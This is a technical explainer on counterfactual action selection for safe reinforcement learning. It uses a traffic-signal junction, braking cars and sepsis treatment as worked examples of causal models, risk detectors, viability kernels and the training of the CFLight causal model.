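# Choosing a safer action by simulating alternatives: counterfactual action selection in reinforcement learning

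## What the method does and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Rare dangers are hard to learn this way, because an action that brings a high reward ninety-nine times may cause an accident the next time. Counterfactual action selection is a technique for making such an agent safer. When the intended action looks unsafe, the agent simulates alternatives with a learned model of cause and effect, discards those it predicts to be unsafe, and takes the most rewarding of the rest. Engineers can also run the simulation after an accident to find which other action would have avoided it, and train the agent on the answer.

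### A junction with a dangerous left turn

In an example from *CFLight* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a learning agent controls the traffic signal at a junction. In a permitted phase, cars going straight and cars turning left have a green light at the same time, and drivers turning left must find a gap in the oncoming traffic. This keeps traffic moving but puts turning cars in the path of anyone coming fast from the other side. A protected phase removes the conflict but makes waits longer. *CFLight* describes the protected phase in one place as separating left turns from straight traffic and in another as prohibiting left turns. Under either description, no car turns left across moving oncoming traffic.

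Suppose the agent is about to show the permitted phase while one car approaches at high speed and another waits to turn left across its path. The method has five steps.

1. Flag the state. The intended action led, or is predicted to lead, to an unsafe outcome, here a collision.
2. List the candidate actions, meaning the alternatives open to the agent in that state. Here they include the protected phase.
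3. Simulate each candidate with the causal model, to predict where the cars will be next and what reward will follow.
4. Screen the candidates. Any that fails the safety constraint drops out, however quickly it would clear the traffic.
5. Choose, from those that remain, the candidate with the highest advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state.

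### State, action, reward and advantage

The state, s, describes the situation in which the agent acts. Li and colleagues represent it as a 60-by-60 grid containing the speed and position of each car. The action, a, is the phase to show next. A policy, π, gives the probability that the agent will choose each action in each state. The reward, r, is the number the agent receives after an action. In CFLight, the reward decreases as the number of collisions and total waiting time increase, with equal weight given to each.

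A phase affects traffic for some time after it ends, so the agent has to add up future rewards. It multiplies each by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay. Li and colleagues set γ to 0.99, at which a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Two standard quantities follow, which da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define in the usual way, and the advantage is the difference between them:

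V(s) = the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s, if the agent follows its policy

Q(s,a) = the same sum, if the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

In an invented example at the junction, the reward counts only waiting time, and Q is −20 for the permitted phase and −30 for the protected one. If the policy shows the permitted phase 80% of the time, V is 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−30) = −22. The permitted phase then has an advantage of +2 and the protected phase −8, so an agent that looked only at advantage would pick the permitted phase, which is the dangerous one. Adding collisions to the reward may not change this. If a crash subtracts 500 from the reward and follows the permitted phase one time in a hundred, Q for that phase falls by 5 to −25, which is still higher than −30. Because an average can hide a rare disaster, the method applies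 the safety constraint before it compares advantages.

Unlike Q alone, the advantage separates the value of an action from the value of the state, because it subtracts V. A high Q may mean only that the agent is in a good state, such as an almost empty junction at night. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*, note that a high value for a hospital patient may reflect either a good treatment or a patient who was nearly ready to go home.

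### The causal model and its noise term

Simulating a candidate requires a model of how the junction responds to a signal. The method uses a structural causal model (SCM). Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the general definition. An SCM has four parts: variables inside the model, background variables outside it, a function that fixes each inside variable from its causes, and a probability distribution over the background variables. For the junction, Li and colleagues need two functions:

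s′ = M₁(s, a, uₛ)

r = M₂(s, a, uᵣ)

Here s′ is the next state, and uₛ and uᵣ are values of the noise term U, which stands for everything that affects the outcome but is neither in the recorded state nor chosen by the agent. At the junction, this could include a wet road or a driver who looks away for a second. Both functions are deterministic, so the state, phase and noise together fix the outcome, and all the uncertainty comes from U.

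An ordinary predictive model, by contrast, gives a probability for each next state. It can estimate that the chance of a collision under the permitted phase is one in a hundred, but it has no input for the circumstances of one particular evening. Lu and colleagues point out that a model without such an input cannot directly produce counterfactual outcomes, because it cannot hold those circumstances fixed while the action changes.

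Li and colleagues assume that the noise is independent of both state and action. The assumption fails if whoever chose the logged actions could see something that the log leaves out. Suppose a human operator ran the signal and showed the protected phase mostly in heavy rain, and nobody recorded the weather. The protected phase would then look more dangerous in the log than it is. This kind of bias can even reverse which of two options looks better. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, physicians give one treatment to their oldest patients and a second to everyone else. For one value of the example's free parameter, none of the patients on the first treatment recover, against 25% on the second. Yet 40% would recover if every patient received the first treatment, compared with 20% if every patient received the second.

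The notation do(a) marks this difference. P(s′ | s, a) is how often s′ followed s when someone chose a. A safety decision requires P(s′ | s, do(a)), which is how often s′ would follow s if the agent set the action to a regardless of anything else.

### Before acting and after an accident

Two different procedures go by the name "counterfactual" in this literature. They share most of their steps but answer different questions.

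In the first case, the fast car is still approaching and the agent has yet to set the signal. The agent has no outcome from which to infer whether the turning driver will misjudge the gap, so it has to sample new noise from its distribution, usually many times, and see how often each phase ends in a collision. The result is an interventional prediction, which estimates what will probably happen if the agent takes a given action. As an example of this kind of question, Bareinboim and colleagues ask whether braking hard will avoid an accident.

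The second procedure applies after the collision has happened. From the state, phase and result in the log, an engineer can infer the noise that must have been present, a step called abduction. The engineer then runs the model with the same noise but the protected phase, to predict what would have happened that evening under that phase. This is a counterfactual prediction in the strict sense. In Bareinboim and colleagues' example, the corresponding question is whether the hard braking prevented the accident.

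The two answers can disagree. Before the event, the protected phase may carry a tenth of the permitted phase's risk, making it clearly the better choice. Afterwards, abduction may indicate that an oncoming driver would have hit someone under either phase. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) builds on this difference in a design for robot manipulation, published without experimental results. Its planner calculates in hindsight how much better the best alternative would have done. If no available action could have improved the outcome, the agent's choice was not at fault.

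| Step | Before acting | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Predict that the intended phase will end in a collision | Find the collision in the log and go back to the state before it |
| List | Take the phases open to the agent now | Take the phases that were open to it then |
| Simulate | Draw the noise afresh (interventional prediction) | Infer the noise by abduction and reuse it (counterfactual prediction) |
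| Screen | Drop phases with too high a predicted risk | Drop phases under which a collision would still have occurred |
| Choose | Take the highest advantage among the rest | Take the highest advantage among the rest |
| Use the result | Override the intended phase before the signal shows it | Retrain the policy, since the accident itself is past |

The table separates its columns a little too sharply, because some hidden conditions last. If the last ten cars all braked late, the road is probably wet, and the agent can infer this before it acts. Yang and colleagues' planner therefore infers lasting physical properties, such as friction, from the history so far and draws new values only for momentary disturbances. After a failed attempt, it keeps its friction estimate for the next try and discards the old disturbance, which will not recur.

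An agent does not always need a causal model to choose an action in advance. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) studies a planner that simulates each candidate action over several steps, discards the unsafe ones, picks the one with the most predicted progress towards a goal, and defers if none is left. Madapathi notes that an ordinary predictive model can learn to predict the effects of actions correctly from logged data if the agent sees the full state, no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome, and the data cover the relevant actions. Causal structure should help most where data are scarce or the candidates are unlike anything in training. In his synthetic tests, the causal planner's lead was largest when an action changed two variables at once, which never happened in the training data. Working out in hindsight what another action would have done does require a causal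 model with a noise term, because the method has to infer the noise from what happened.

In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) liken the two kinds of prediction to generating something new and editing something that exists. They use the second kind to train policies. Their algorithm compares the return the agent got with the returns it would have got from other actions under the same chance events, so that the policy update reflects the action and not the circumstances. They argue that such edits are easier to learn than full predictions when the surroundings are harder to predict than the effect of the action. A busy junction may well meet that condition, since changing one signal phase alters the paths of a few cars while the rest of the traffic arrives as it would have anyway.

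### From replayed episodes to traffic safety

The reinforcement learning version of this idea goes back to *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018), which aimed to get more out of logged data, not to improve safety. The paper showed that any standard decision problem can be rewritten as an SCM. Its algorithm infers the scenario, meaning the noise behind a logged episode, and replays the episode with other actions. The researchers tested it on a box-pushing puzzle in which each tile had a 90% chance at every step of appearing empty, whatever was on it, so the algorithm had to infer the starting layout.

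Without any logged steps, Buesing and colleagues' model generated layouts that were often impossible to solve, and its estimates of a policy's performance were far off. The estimates improved as the model was given more of each episode, up to all 50 steps. Policies trained on layouts inferred from whole episodes also did better than policies trained on layouts guessed from the first observation alone, which is all an agent has when it first acts. But the researchers gave the algorithm the true rules of the puzzle, which nobody could do for driver behaviour in traffic, and had it learn only the distribution of layouts.

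Lu and colleagues removed that condition. They trained neural networks to learn the transition function and recover the noise from data, and they proved that the counterfactual outcome is well determined if the next state always moves in one direction as the noise increases. They were motivated by medicine, where patient records are few and experimenting with treatments is dangerous. They tested the method on a simulated pole-balancing task and on intensive-care records of 15,656 patients with sepsis.

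Li and colleagues, in a paper that appeared in December 2025 and was accepted for KDD 2026, applied the same type of network and a version of the same theorem to accidents. When a simulated collision occurs, CFLight returns to the state before it, runs the alternative phases through the learned SCM, and adds the results to the policy's training data. Its three variants put the counterfactual results into the reward (CFLight-R), the training loss (CFLight-Loss) or the Q-value (CFLight-Q). Their explanation of CFLight-Loss includes the rule of choosing the safe candidate with the highest advantage. On a synthetic junction, CFLight-Loss had 93.1% fewer collisions than an agent trained for traffic flow alone, though a safety-trained agent without the counterfactual part achieved nearly the same reduction.

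CFLight's timing places it in the right-hand column of the table, because the published training procedure has no step that overrides a phase before the signal shows it. It is less clear whether CFLight's predictions are counterfactual in the strict sense, since the theorem requires noise inferred from the collision, while the pseudocode specifies only that the noise is "initialized".

### Penalties and shields

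Most work on safe reinforcement learning takes one of two other routes. The first is to penalise violations during training, either by subtracting reward for each collision or by capping the expected number, as Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel did in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). The agent learns from a penalty that the permitted phase turned out badly, but it has to try the protected phase to find out how that would have done in the same traffic. Hindsight simulation is meant to supply the missing comparison. The second route is shielding, in which a separate component checks each action and replaces unsafe ones before they take effect. Researchers are still developing it, in *RECREG* (2026) and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), among others. An agent that simulates alternatives before acting does much the same job as a shield, but designers of shields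 usually start from a model they trust enough to prove something about the actions that pass. A causal model learned from traffic data comes with no such proof. The approaches can also be combined, and all three CFLight variants use an ordinary safety term alongside the counterfactual one.

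## Flagging an unsafe state and listing the alternatives

The method can fail before it simulates anything, either because it does not flag a dangerous state and the agent takes its intended action there, or because the list of candidate actions has no safe one. Engineers can design the method to flag states by waiting for an accident, by predicting one, or by computing from a complete model of the environment which states lead to one.

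### Waiting for an accident

CFLight flags unsafe states by rewinding from each simulated collision. If a different signal phase avoids the collision, Li and colleagues treat the original phase as a cause of it. Because every flag follows a collision, none is a false alarm, although some of the collisions may have been unavoidable.

The drawback is that this method needs a crash to flag an unsafe state. Crashes are harmless in a simulator, and Li and colleagues made them common by giving drivers a 40% chance of ignoring conflicting vehicles at the junction. On a real road, every flag would require an accident, and most dangerous decisions would go unflagged because they wouldn't cause one.

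### Predicting a violation

A detector can instead estimate the risk of each intended action and raise a flag when the estimate crosses a threshold. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a neural network, which they call a safety critic, to estimate

Q_risk(s,a) = E[c₀ + γ_risk c₁ + γ_risk² c₂ + …]

Here cₖ is 1 if the agent violates the constraint k steps from now and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends at the first violation. When γ_risk is 1, the sum is the probability that a violation ever happens. If Q_risk for the intended action exceeds the threshold, a separate recovery policy acts instead. The critic learns first from recorded violations, so the agent has to commit fewer itself.

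A γ_risk below 1 makes distant dangers count for less, so it limits how early a state can be flagged. With γ_risk at 0.8 and a threshold of 0.2, a state seven steps before a crash that is certain to happen scores 0.21 and is flagged, while a state eight steps before it scores 0.17 and is not. An engineer therefore has to choose γ_risk and the threshold together.

The threshold also changes how the agent behaves. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), a simulated robot had to reach a goal beyond two pits of lava while random noise disturbed its movements. With a threshold of 0.05 it took a long detour around both pits, and with 0.2 it went straight between them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) gives an approximate formula for the timing of the flag:

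T / H ≈ (η − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

T is the number of steps before the flag, H is the number before the violation, η is the threshold and p₀ is the risk at the start. If a violation comes after 20 steps and the starting risk is 0.1, a threshold of 0.4 raises the flag at about step 7 and a threshold of 0.9 at about step 18. The formula describes a risk that climbs steadily, and there is much less warning when a driver suddenly swerves.

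Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, set the threshold by conformal calibration. They take n unsafe actions that the detector has not trained on, score each for risk, and choose an acceptable miss rate δ. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. With 199 unsafe examples and a miss rate of 5%, k is 10. The detector then misses a new unsafe action at most 5% of the time, averaged over possible calibration sets, provided the action comes from the same distribution as the examples. A 5% guarantee needs at least 19 examples.

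This guarantee does not limit false flags, and Mootz and colleagues prove that some may be unavoidable. They sort similar situations and actions into cells and consider a detector that makes one decision per cell. To stop every recorded hazard, the detector must also refuse every safe action that shares a cell with one. If 120 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with a hazard, it must refuse at least 12% of all safe actions. A finer detector can separate cases within a cell, but not situations that look identical in its input. CFLight's grid of speeds and positions does not record friction, so a wet junction and a dry one can look the same.

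Mootz and colleagues compared three detector designs on a visual navigation task at the same guaranteed miss rate. The best design had its own image encoder, trained only on safety labels, instead of using the planner's representation. It rejected the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose 1% of states are dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 states, 100 are dangerous, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 safe states, so only 95 of the 590 flagged states, about 16%, are dangerous.

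Each false flag uses computing time and may replace a good action with a slower one. In the invented junction example, the protected phase involves 10 more units of waiting than the permitted phase. If every flag leads to the protected phase, the 590 flags add 5,900 units of waiting, or about 62 for each real danger caught. With a crash counted as 500 units, the extra waiting is worthwhile only if more than about 12% of dangerous states would otherwise end in a crash.

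Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few dangerous states. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe states instead of 5%, about 66% of its flags would be real. The share of real flags also falls as the agent improves and dangerous states become rarer. Once only 0.1% of states are dangerous, fewer than 2% of the original detector's flags would be real, so an engineer should recalculate this share after each round of training.

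Adding the intended action to the candidate list is a safeguard that takes little extra computation. The causal model then tests the action a second time, and the agent can keep it if it passes. If that test had the same error rates as the detector and made its errors independently, about 90 real dangers and 25 false alarms would remain. This would raise the share of alarms that are real to 78%, but the agent would miss five more dangers. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since a detector and a causal model trained on the same data are likely to share some mistakes.

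In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi, Killian and colleagues used hospital data to look for sepsis patients whom no later treatment could save. One network estimated the lowest achievable probability of death, and another estimated the highest achievable probability of recovery. They red-flagged a patient when the median estimate across 25 treatment options was above 25% for death and below 75% for recovery.

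Up to 48 hours before death, the detector raised red flags for 2.7% of the patients who died and wrongly flagged 0.2% of survivors. In the full test group of 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, those rates would give about eight correct flags and five false ones. More than a third of the flags would be wrong, despite the low false-positive rate, because the detector catches so few of the patients who die.

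### Checking the policy with a complete model

If engineers can write down every state and transition probability, they can use probabilistic model checking to compute the probability of a failure from all the states that a policy can reach, rather than estimate it from examples. In *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, Gross and Spieker (2024) used this method to find bad decisions and then asked a language model for replacements.

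The test used a simulated cleaning robot with nine actions, including charging, cleaning, idling and moving to the next room. The procedure had four steps.

1. A model checker called Storm computes how likely the trained policy is to reach a given failure.
2. The program extracts every pair of state and action that leads directly to that failure.
3. GPT-4 Turbo receives a description of the environment and one such pair, explains what went wrong, and proposes another action.
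4. Storm checks the policy again with the replacements in place.

For comparison, Gross and Spieker also replaced each bad action with the policy's own second choice. They tried describing the environment to the language model both in plain English and in PRISM, the formal code that defines it. The table gives the probability of each failure.

| Failure | Original policy | Language model, plain English | Language model, PRISM code | Policy's second choice |
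|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running out of energy | 60.3% | 40.6% | 42.2% | 66.0% |
| Charging wrongly | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Changing rooms wrongly | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Idling wrongly | 2.3% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

The language model with the English description beat the simple substitute only on energy, and the wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. A description written for the energy problem cut the failure rate to 26.5%, compared with 40.6% for the general one. Gross and Spieker reviewed the first 44 explanations for energy failures and judged about three quarters correct, though they acknowledged that such judgements can be subjective. Two of the repairs in the table made the robot less safe than before, so the second check is essential.

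In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) went on to have language models write and repair the whole policy. The language model writes every weight of a small neural network, and Storm checks the result. If the policy fails, the language model receives the computed probability and a sample of the policy's decisions, and edits the weights. In one test, a taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger while it had less than four units of fuel. All six runs produced a policy that met this requirement with probability 1.

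In one of those runs, Gross found that an intermediate repair raised the share of states where the policy chose an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4%, but cut the probability of meeting the requirement from 1 to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker restored the probability to 1. A policy can therefore be right in almost every state and still fail every time if one of its few errors lies on the path it takes.

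The largest environment in that study had 16,496 states. CFLight's grid has 3,600 cells, which would allow 2³⁶⁰⁰ arrangements even if each cell could only be empty or occupied. Exhaustive checking suits small, fully specified tasks, and its answers can be no more accurate than the transition probabilities supplied to it.

### How far back to go

After the repair, the cleaning robot still ran out of energy about 40% of the time. Gross and Spieker's approach changes only the last action before a failure, and a robot with an almost empty battery may have needed to charge several steps earlier.

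The boundary that matters is the edge of the viability kernel. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, define the kernel as the set of states from which the agent can still satisfy every constraint:

Viability kernel = {s₀ : for every noise sequence there are actions a₀, a₁, … that avoid every violation}

The actions may differ from one noise sequence to the next, so the definition assumes foresight that the agent does not have. A real agent may need to act before it reaches the edge.

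A car's braking distance shows how far the edge can lie from the accident. With speed v, friction coefficient μ and gravity g, the distance is v² / (2μg). Vaskov and colleagues tested a simulated rover on surfaces with friction between 0.3 and 1.0, with a decision every half second. Take a car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) under the same conditions, heading for a stationary obstacle:

| | Friction 1.0 | Friction 0.3 |
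|---|---|---|
| Distance needed to stop | 11.5 m | 38.2 m |
| Distance left one step before impact | 7.5 m | 7.5 m |
| Impact speed if full braking starts there | 8.8 m/s | 13.4 m/s |
| Latest step at which braking avoids the crash | 2 before impact | 6 before impact |

A flag one step before impact comes too late on either surface if braking is the only way to avoid the collision. A traffic signal needs an even earlier flag, because drivers have to see the new light and react, and one second of reaction time adds 15 metres to the stopping distance. Li and colleagues don't report how many seconds they rewind. Their simulator advances in half-second steps, so rewinding one step would often leave no signal phase that could help, while rewinding to the signal's previous decision might leave several.

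A detector can allow for this if it learns to predict the loss of the last escape route instead of the crash itself. Mootz and colleagues label an action as a hazard if a fixed backup policy can no longer bring the system to safety afterwards. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes detectors that learn a value for each state:

V(z) = min{l(z), max over a of V(z′)}

Here z is the detector's internal representation of the state, z′ is the next one, and l(z) is the current safety margin, which is negative in a failure. V is the smallest margin the agent will reach if it takes the safest possible actions. A negative V means that failure is unavoidable, so an engineer can set the threshold above zero to flag states where failure can still be avoided. The safety critic in *Recovery RL* instead measures the risk under the policy the agent actually follows, which can be high even when other actions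 would keep the agent safe.

Fatemi and colleagues call a state a dead end if a bad outcome is certain whatever the agent does. In states between the kernel and a dead end, the agent can still escape under some noise sequences but not all. In their hospital data, the estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag, when the model rated other treatments safer than those given. Each step covered four hours, so an analyst looking for the decision that mattered should start at least one or two steps before the flag.

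For most systems, nobody can compute the kernel exactly. Vaskov and colleagues instead used the set of states from which a fixed default policy stays safe, which is smaller and easier to test. For the rover, this policy brakes as hard as possible and steers towards the centre of the corridor. This set is conservative, since trained policies sometimes stayed safe where the default did not.

An engineer can use the same test to set the rewind depth. The program steps back from the accident one state at a time, tries each candidate action in that state, and then lets the default policy take over. It stops at the first state where some candidate avoids the accident, because predictions become less reliable the further back they start. With ten actions and six steps, this takes at most 60 simulations for each noise sequence.

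### Changing more than one action

Sometimes changing a single action is not enough. A car may have to brake and then steer, for example. With ten possible actions at each of six steps, trying every sequence would take a million simulations.

*Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) limits the search to sequences that differ from a recorded one in at most k actions. The program infers the noise at each step by abduction and looks for the changes that would have led to the best total outcome. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. With 25 possible treatments, 12 steps and up to three changes, there are more than three million possible sequences.

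Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez use A*, a search algorithm that follows the most promising partial sequences first. It ranks them using an upper limit on how good the rest of each sequence could be. To obtain this limit, they assume that similar patients develop similarly under the same treatment and the same noise. The search then took about as much work as checking 7,355 complete sequences, and it still guaranteed the best answer under the model.

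The paper applied the method to records of 15,992 sepsis patients, using a standard score of organ failure. With up to three changes, the model predicted a median improvement of 5%, but for 176 patients it predicted at least 15%. Allowing more changes brought diminishing gains. The paper recommends that experts look closely at the unusual cases, which is sensible because nobody can check the predictions against what would really have happened.

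A weakness of this approach for accident analysis is that, apart from the k changes, it replays the recorded actions even after the situation has diverged from the record. A driver who had braked earlier would not have made the same steering movements afterwards. Letting a policy choose the remaining actions avoids this problem, but the result then depends on that policy as well as on the changes.

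### Building the list of candidates

When the agent has only a few discrete actions, it can try them all. CFLight has ten, and its pseudocode loops over every one, although the accompanying text describes drawing an action at random. Looping is better for finding a safe action because a random draw can miss one. It also takes little time. Li and colleagues report that their model generated 2,000 samples in 0.79 seconds, enough to test ten actions with 200 noise values each.

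A continuous action, such as a steering angle or a drug dose, has too many possible values to list. Lu and colleagues draw alternatives uniformly from the permitted range. This works well for their purpose of adding varied examples to the training data, but poorly for finding a rare safe action. If 5% of the range is safe, 20 random draws have a 36% chance of including no safe action, and the agent needs 59 draws for a 95% chance of at least one. If it must choose both steering and braking, and 10% of each range is safe, only 1% of combinations are safe and it needs 299 draws for the same chance.

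The cross-entropy method searches such spaces in rounds. The program might draw 100 actions from a bell curve over the range, simulate each, keep the best ten, and fit a narrower curve to those ten for the next round. After five rounds it has run 500 simulations, most of them near the best actions it has found. To respect the safety constraint, the program should rank every safe action above every unsafe one, and rank the unsafe ones from lowest predicted risk to highest. The search can then move toward lower risk even if the first round contains no safe actions.

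The method can fail when there are two separate ways to avoid the danger. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a single bell curve fitted to both groups of actions is centred on the obstacle. Running the search from several starting points reduces this problem. A longer list of candidate actions also gives the causal model more chances to misclassify a dangerous action as safe.

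### Keeping the default action on the list

The list of alternatives should always include the default action, such as full braking, regardless of how the list is built. Random search can easily miss full braking because it lies at the end of the range. Vaskov and colleagues had a similar problem with a simulated tractor-trailer. Avoiding all harm required exactly the maximum deceleration, which their learning algorithm could not easily sample from a bell curve.

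Including the default can also guarantee that the list contains a safe action. Mootz and colleagues prove this for a system without random disturbances. If the backup policy can bring the system to safety from the current state, it can still do so after one step of that policy. An agent therefore always has a safe option if it starts in such a state, always has the backup available, and rejects every action that would leave this set of states. With random disturbances or an imperfect detector, the guarantee holds only with some probability.

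The default is useful even after the agent has left the viability kernel. On the high-friction road in the braking example, full braking one step before impact removes about 65% of the car's kinetic energy. The default is also a baseline for judging the other candidates, so an accident that full braking would not have prevented does not count against the agent in the same way as one the agent caused.

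The choice of default still needs care. Vaskov and colleagues had their tractor-trailer brake by default while holding its wheels at the current angle, and they note that a default with evasive steering would have stayed safe in more states. At the junction, showing red in every direction does not help a car that is already too close to stop. An engineer should therefore simulate the default like any other candidate, and have a separate rule ready for when no action on the list passes.

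## Training the causal model and simulating each alternative

After listing the candidate actions, the program has to predict the result of each one. After an accident, it does this in three steps: abduction, intervention and prediction. A causal model with one equation is enough to show the arithmetic.

### Inferring the noise from one accident

Suppose an agent drives a car behind another car, and its model of the gap between them, in metres, is

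next gap = current gap + effect of the action + U

The gap is 12 m. The agent keeps its speed, which should shrink the gap by 10 m and leave 2 m. Instead, the gap closes to 0 and the cars touch.

1. Abduction: solve the equation for the noise. U = 0 − 12 + 10 = −2, so something outside the model, such as the front car slowing early, cost another 2 m.
2. Intervention: replace the action and change nothing else. Braking has an effect of −4.
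3. Prediction: run the model with the new action and the old noise. 12 − 4 − 2 = 6, so braking would have left a gap of 6 m.

If the program drew fresh noise with a mean of zero, its average prediction for braking would be 8 m. The two methods can also classify different actions as safe. The table adds a third action, easing off slightly, and assumes that fresh noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 m.

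| Action | Effect | Gap with the inferred noise | Average gap with fresh noise | Chance of a collision with fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | −10 | 0 m | 2 m | 31% |
| Ease off | −9 | 1 m | 3 m | 23% |
| Brake | −4 | 6 m | 8 m | 2% |

Easing off would have prevented this accident, but it would end in a collision in almost a quarter of similar situations. An engineer choosing a rule for future use therefore also needs the fresh-noise columns.

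In this equation, U adds the same amount whatever the agent does, so braking always leaves a gap 6 m larger than keeping speed does. The program could add that average gain to the observed gap of 0 and skip abduction. This shortcut fails when the circumstances change how well an action works. If braking gains 8 m on a dry road and 4 m on a wet one, and half the roads are wet, the average gain is still 6 m, but an estimate based on it is wrong by 2 m every time. Yang and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the shortcut equals the variance of the gain across circumstances, which is 4 m² here.

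Their design keeps the useful part of the shortcut by starting from the observed outcome and adding the difference that the model predicts between the two actions under the inferred noise. Suppose the program wrongly infers a U of −1. The model then predicts a gap of 7 m for braking, which is 1 m too large, and 1 m for keeping speed, which is also 1 m too large. Adding the 6 m difference to the observed gap of 0 gives the right answer, 6 m, because the two errors cancel. If the noise also changed the effect of braking, only part of the error would cancel.

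### Three networks trained together

Nobody can write down such an equation for a junction full of cars, so Lu and colleagues learn it from data, and Li and colleagues follow them. Both use a bidirectional conditional generative adversarial network (BiCoGAN), which consists of three neural networks:

- The generator is the causal model. It takes a state, an action and a noise value, and produces the next state. In CFLight it also produces the reward.
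- The encoder works in the opposite direction. It takes the outcome and estimates the state, action and noise that led to it, so it can carry out abduction.
- The discriminator takes a full set of state, action, noise and outcome, and estimates whether the set came from the encoder or the generator.

The log never contains the true noise, so the encoder's estimate can't be compared with a correct answer. Training therefore uses the discriminator to compare two kinds of set. The first combines a recorded outcome with the encoder's estimates of what led to it. The second combines a recorded state and action with randomly drawn noise and the generator's outcome. If even a good discriminator can't distinguish the two kinds, the generator's outcomes look like recorded ones, and the encoder's noise values look like draws from the noise distribution.

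Lu and colleagues' loss, in simplified notation, is

mean of log D(Enc(s′), s′) + mean of log(1 − D(z, Gen(z))) + λR

Here z is the state, action and noise together, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a set came from the encoder. The discriminator learns to raise the first two terms, while the generator and encoder learn to lower them. If D is 0.9 for the encoder's sets and 0.1 for the generator's, the two terms add up to −0.21. If the discriminator can't tell the sets apart and D is 0.5 for both, they add up to −1.39. The last term, R, penalises the encoder's errors in estimating the state and action, which the log does contain.

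Li and colleagues keep the two adversarial terms and add two others:

L = L_DE + L_DM + β L_SR + λ L_mono

L_DE and L_DM are the adversarial terms for the encoder and the generator. L_SR is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded outcomes, and L_mono penalizes negative weights in the generator. Both β and λ are 1.

The effect of L_SR depends on which noise goes into the generator, and Li and colleagues don't specify which noise they use. If the noise comes from the encoder, the term trains the two networks to reproduce what happened, as abduction requires. If the noise is a random draw, it is unrelated to the recorded outcome, and the generator can minimise its squared error by ignoring the noise and predicting the average. For the two cars, it would then predict 8 m for braking even when given the correct U of −2. An engineer can detect this by holding the state and action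 fixed, changing the noise and checking whether the prediction changes.

### The penalty on negative weights

The penalty sums max(0, −W) over the generator's weights, so a weight of −0.3 adds 0.3 to the loss and a positive weight adds nothing. The generator uses ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If none of its weights is negative, raising an input can never lower an output. The penalty is meant to make the outcome move in one direction as the noise increases, as Lu and colleagues' theorem requires.

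Lu and colleagues enforce the condition more strictly. Their network learns a number v and uses eᵛ as the weight, which is positive for any v. For example, a v of −1.2 gives a weight of 0.30. CFLight's penalty allows a weight to stay negative if that reduces the other terms enough.

As Li and colleagues write it, the penalty covers all the generator's weights, including those that connect the state to the outcome. This is a drawback for modeling traffic. A fast car soon leaves its grid cell, so a high value now often means a zero in the same cell at the next step, and a generator with no negative weights cannot represent this. An engineer could instead constrain only the later layers and the first-layer weights on the noise, leaving the first-layer weights on the state and action free. The outcome would still move in only one direction as the noise increases.

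### The size of CFLight's networks

CFLight has separate generators for the next state and the reward. The two generators, the encoder, and the discriminator each have two hidden layers of 600 units.

| Network | Number of outputs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| State generator, M₁ | 3,600 | The 60-by-60 grid at the next step |
| Reward generator, M₂ | 2 | Safety (collisions) and efficiency (waiting time) |
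| Encoder | 7,203 | Estimated state, action and noise |
| Discriminator | 1 | Estimated source of the set |

The two reward outputs let the program screen a phase on predicted collisions alone. With a single combined reward, a large saving in waiting time could offset the penalty for a predicted crash.

Li and colleagues list the noise as having four dimensions, which does not match the size of the encoder. A grid of 3,600 values, one number for the action and four for the noise would make 3,605 outputs, not 7,203. The larger total would fit if the noise were as large as the outcome: 3,600 values for the state, 1 for the action, 3,600 for the state noise and 2 for the reward noise. Anyone who rebuilds CFLight has to choose between these two noise sizes. Four numbers cannot record which of many drivers braked late, so the inferred noise would be only a rough summary of the circumstances. With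 3,602 numbers, the encoder could record far more, but it could also store a copy of the outcome, including effects of the action.

The encoder also doesn't receive the agent's action, although the log records it. Its only inputs are the next state and the reward. For the two cars, a final gap of 0 could mean that the agent kept its speed and U was −2, or that it braked and U was −8, so the encoder has to infer the action to estimate the noise. In Yang and colleagues' design, the network that performs abduction receives the history, the action and the outcome.

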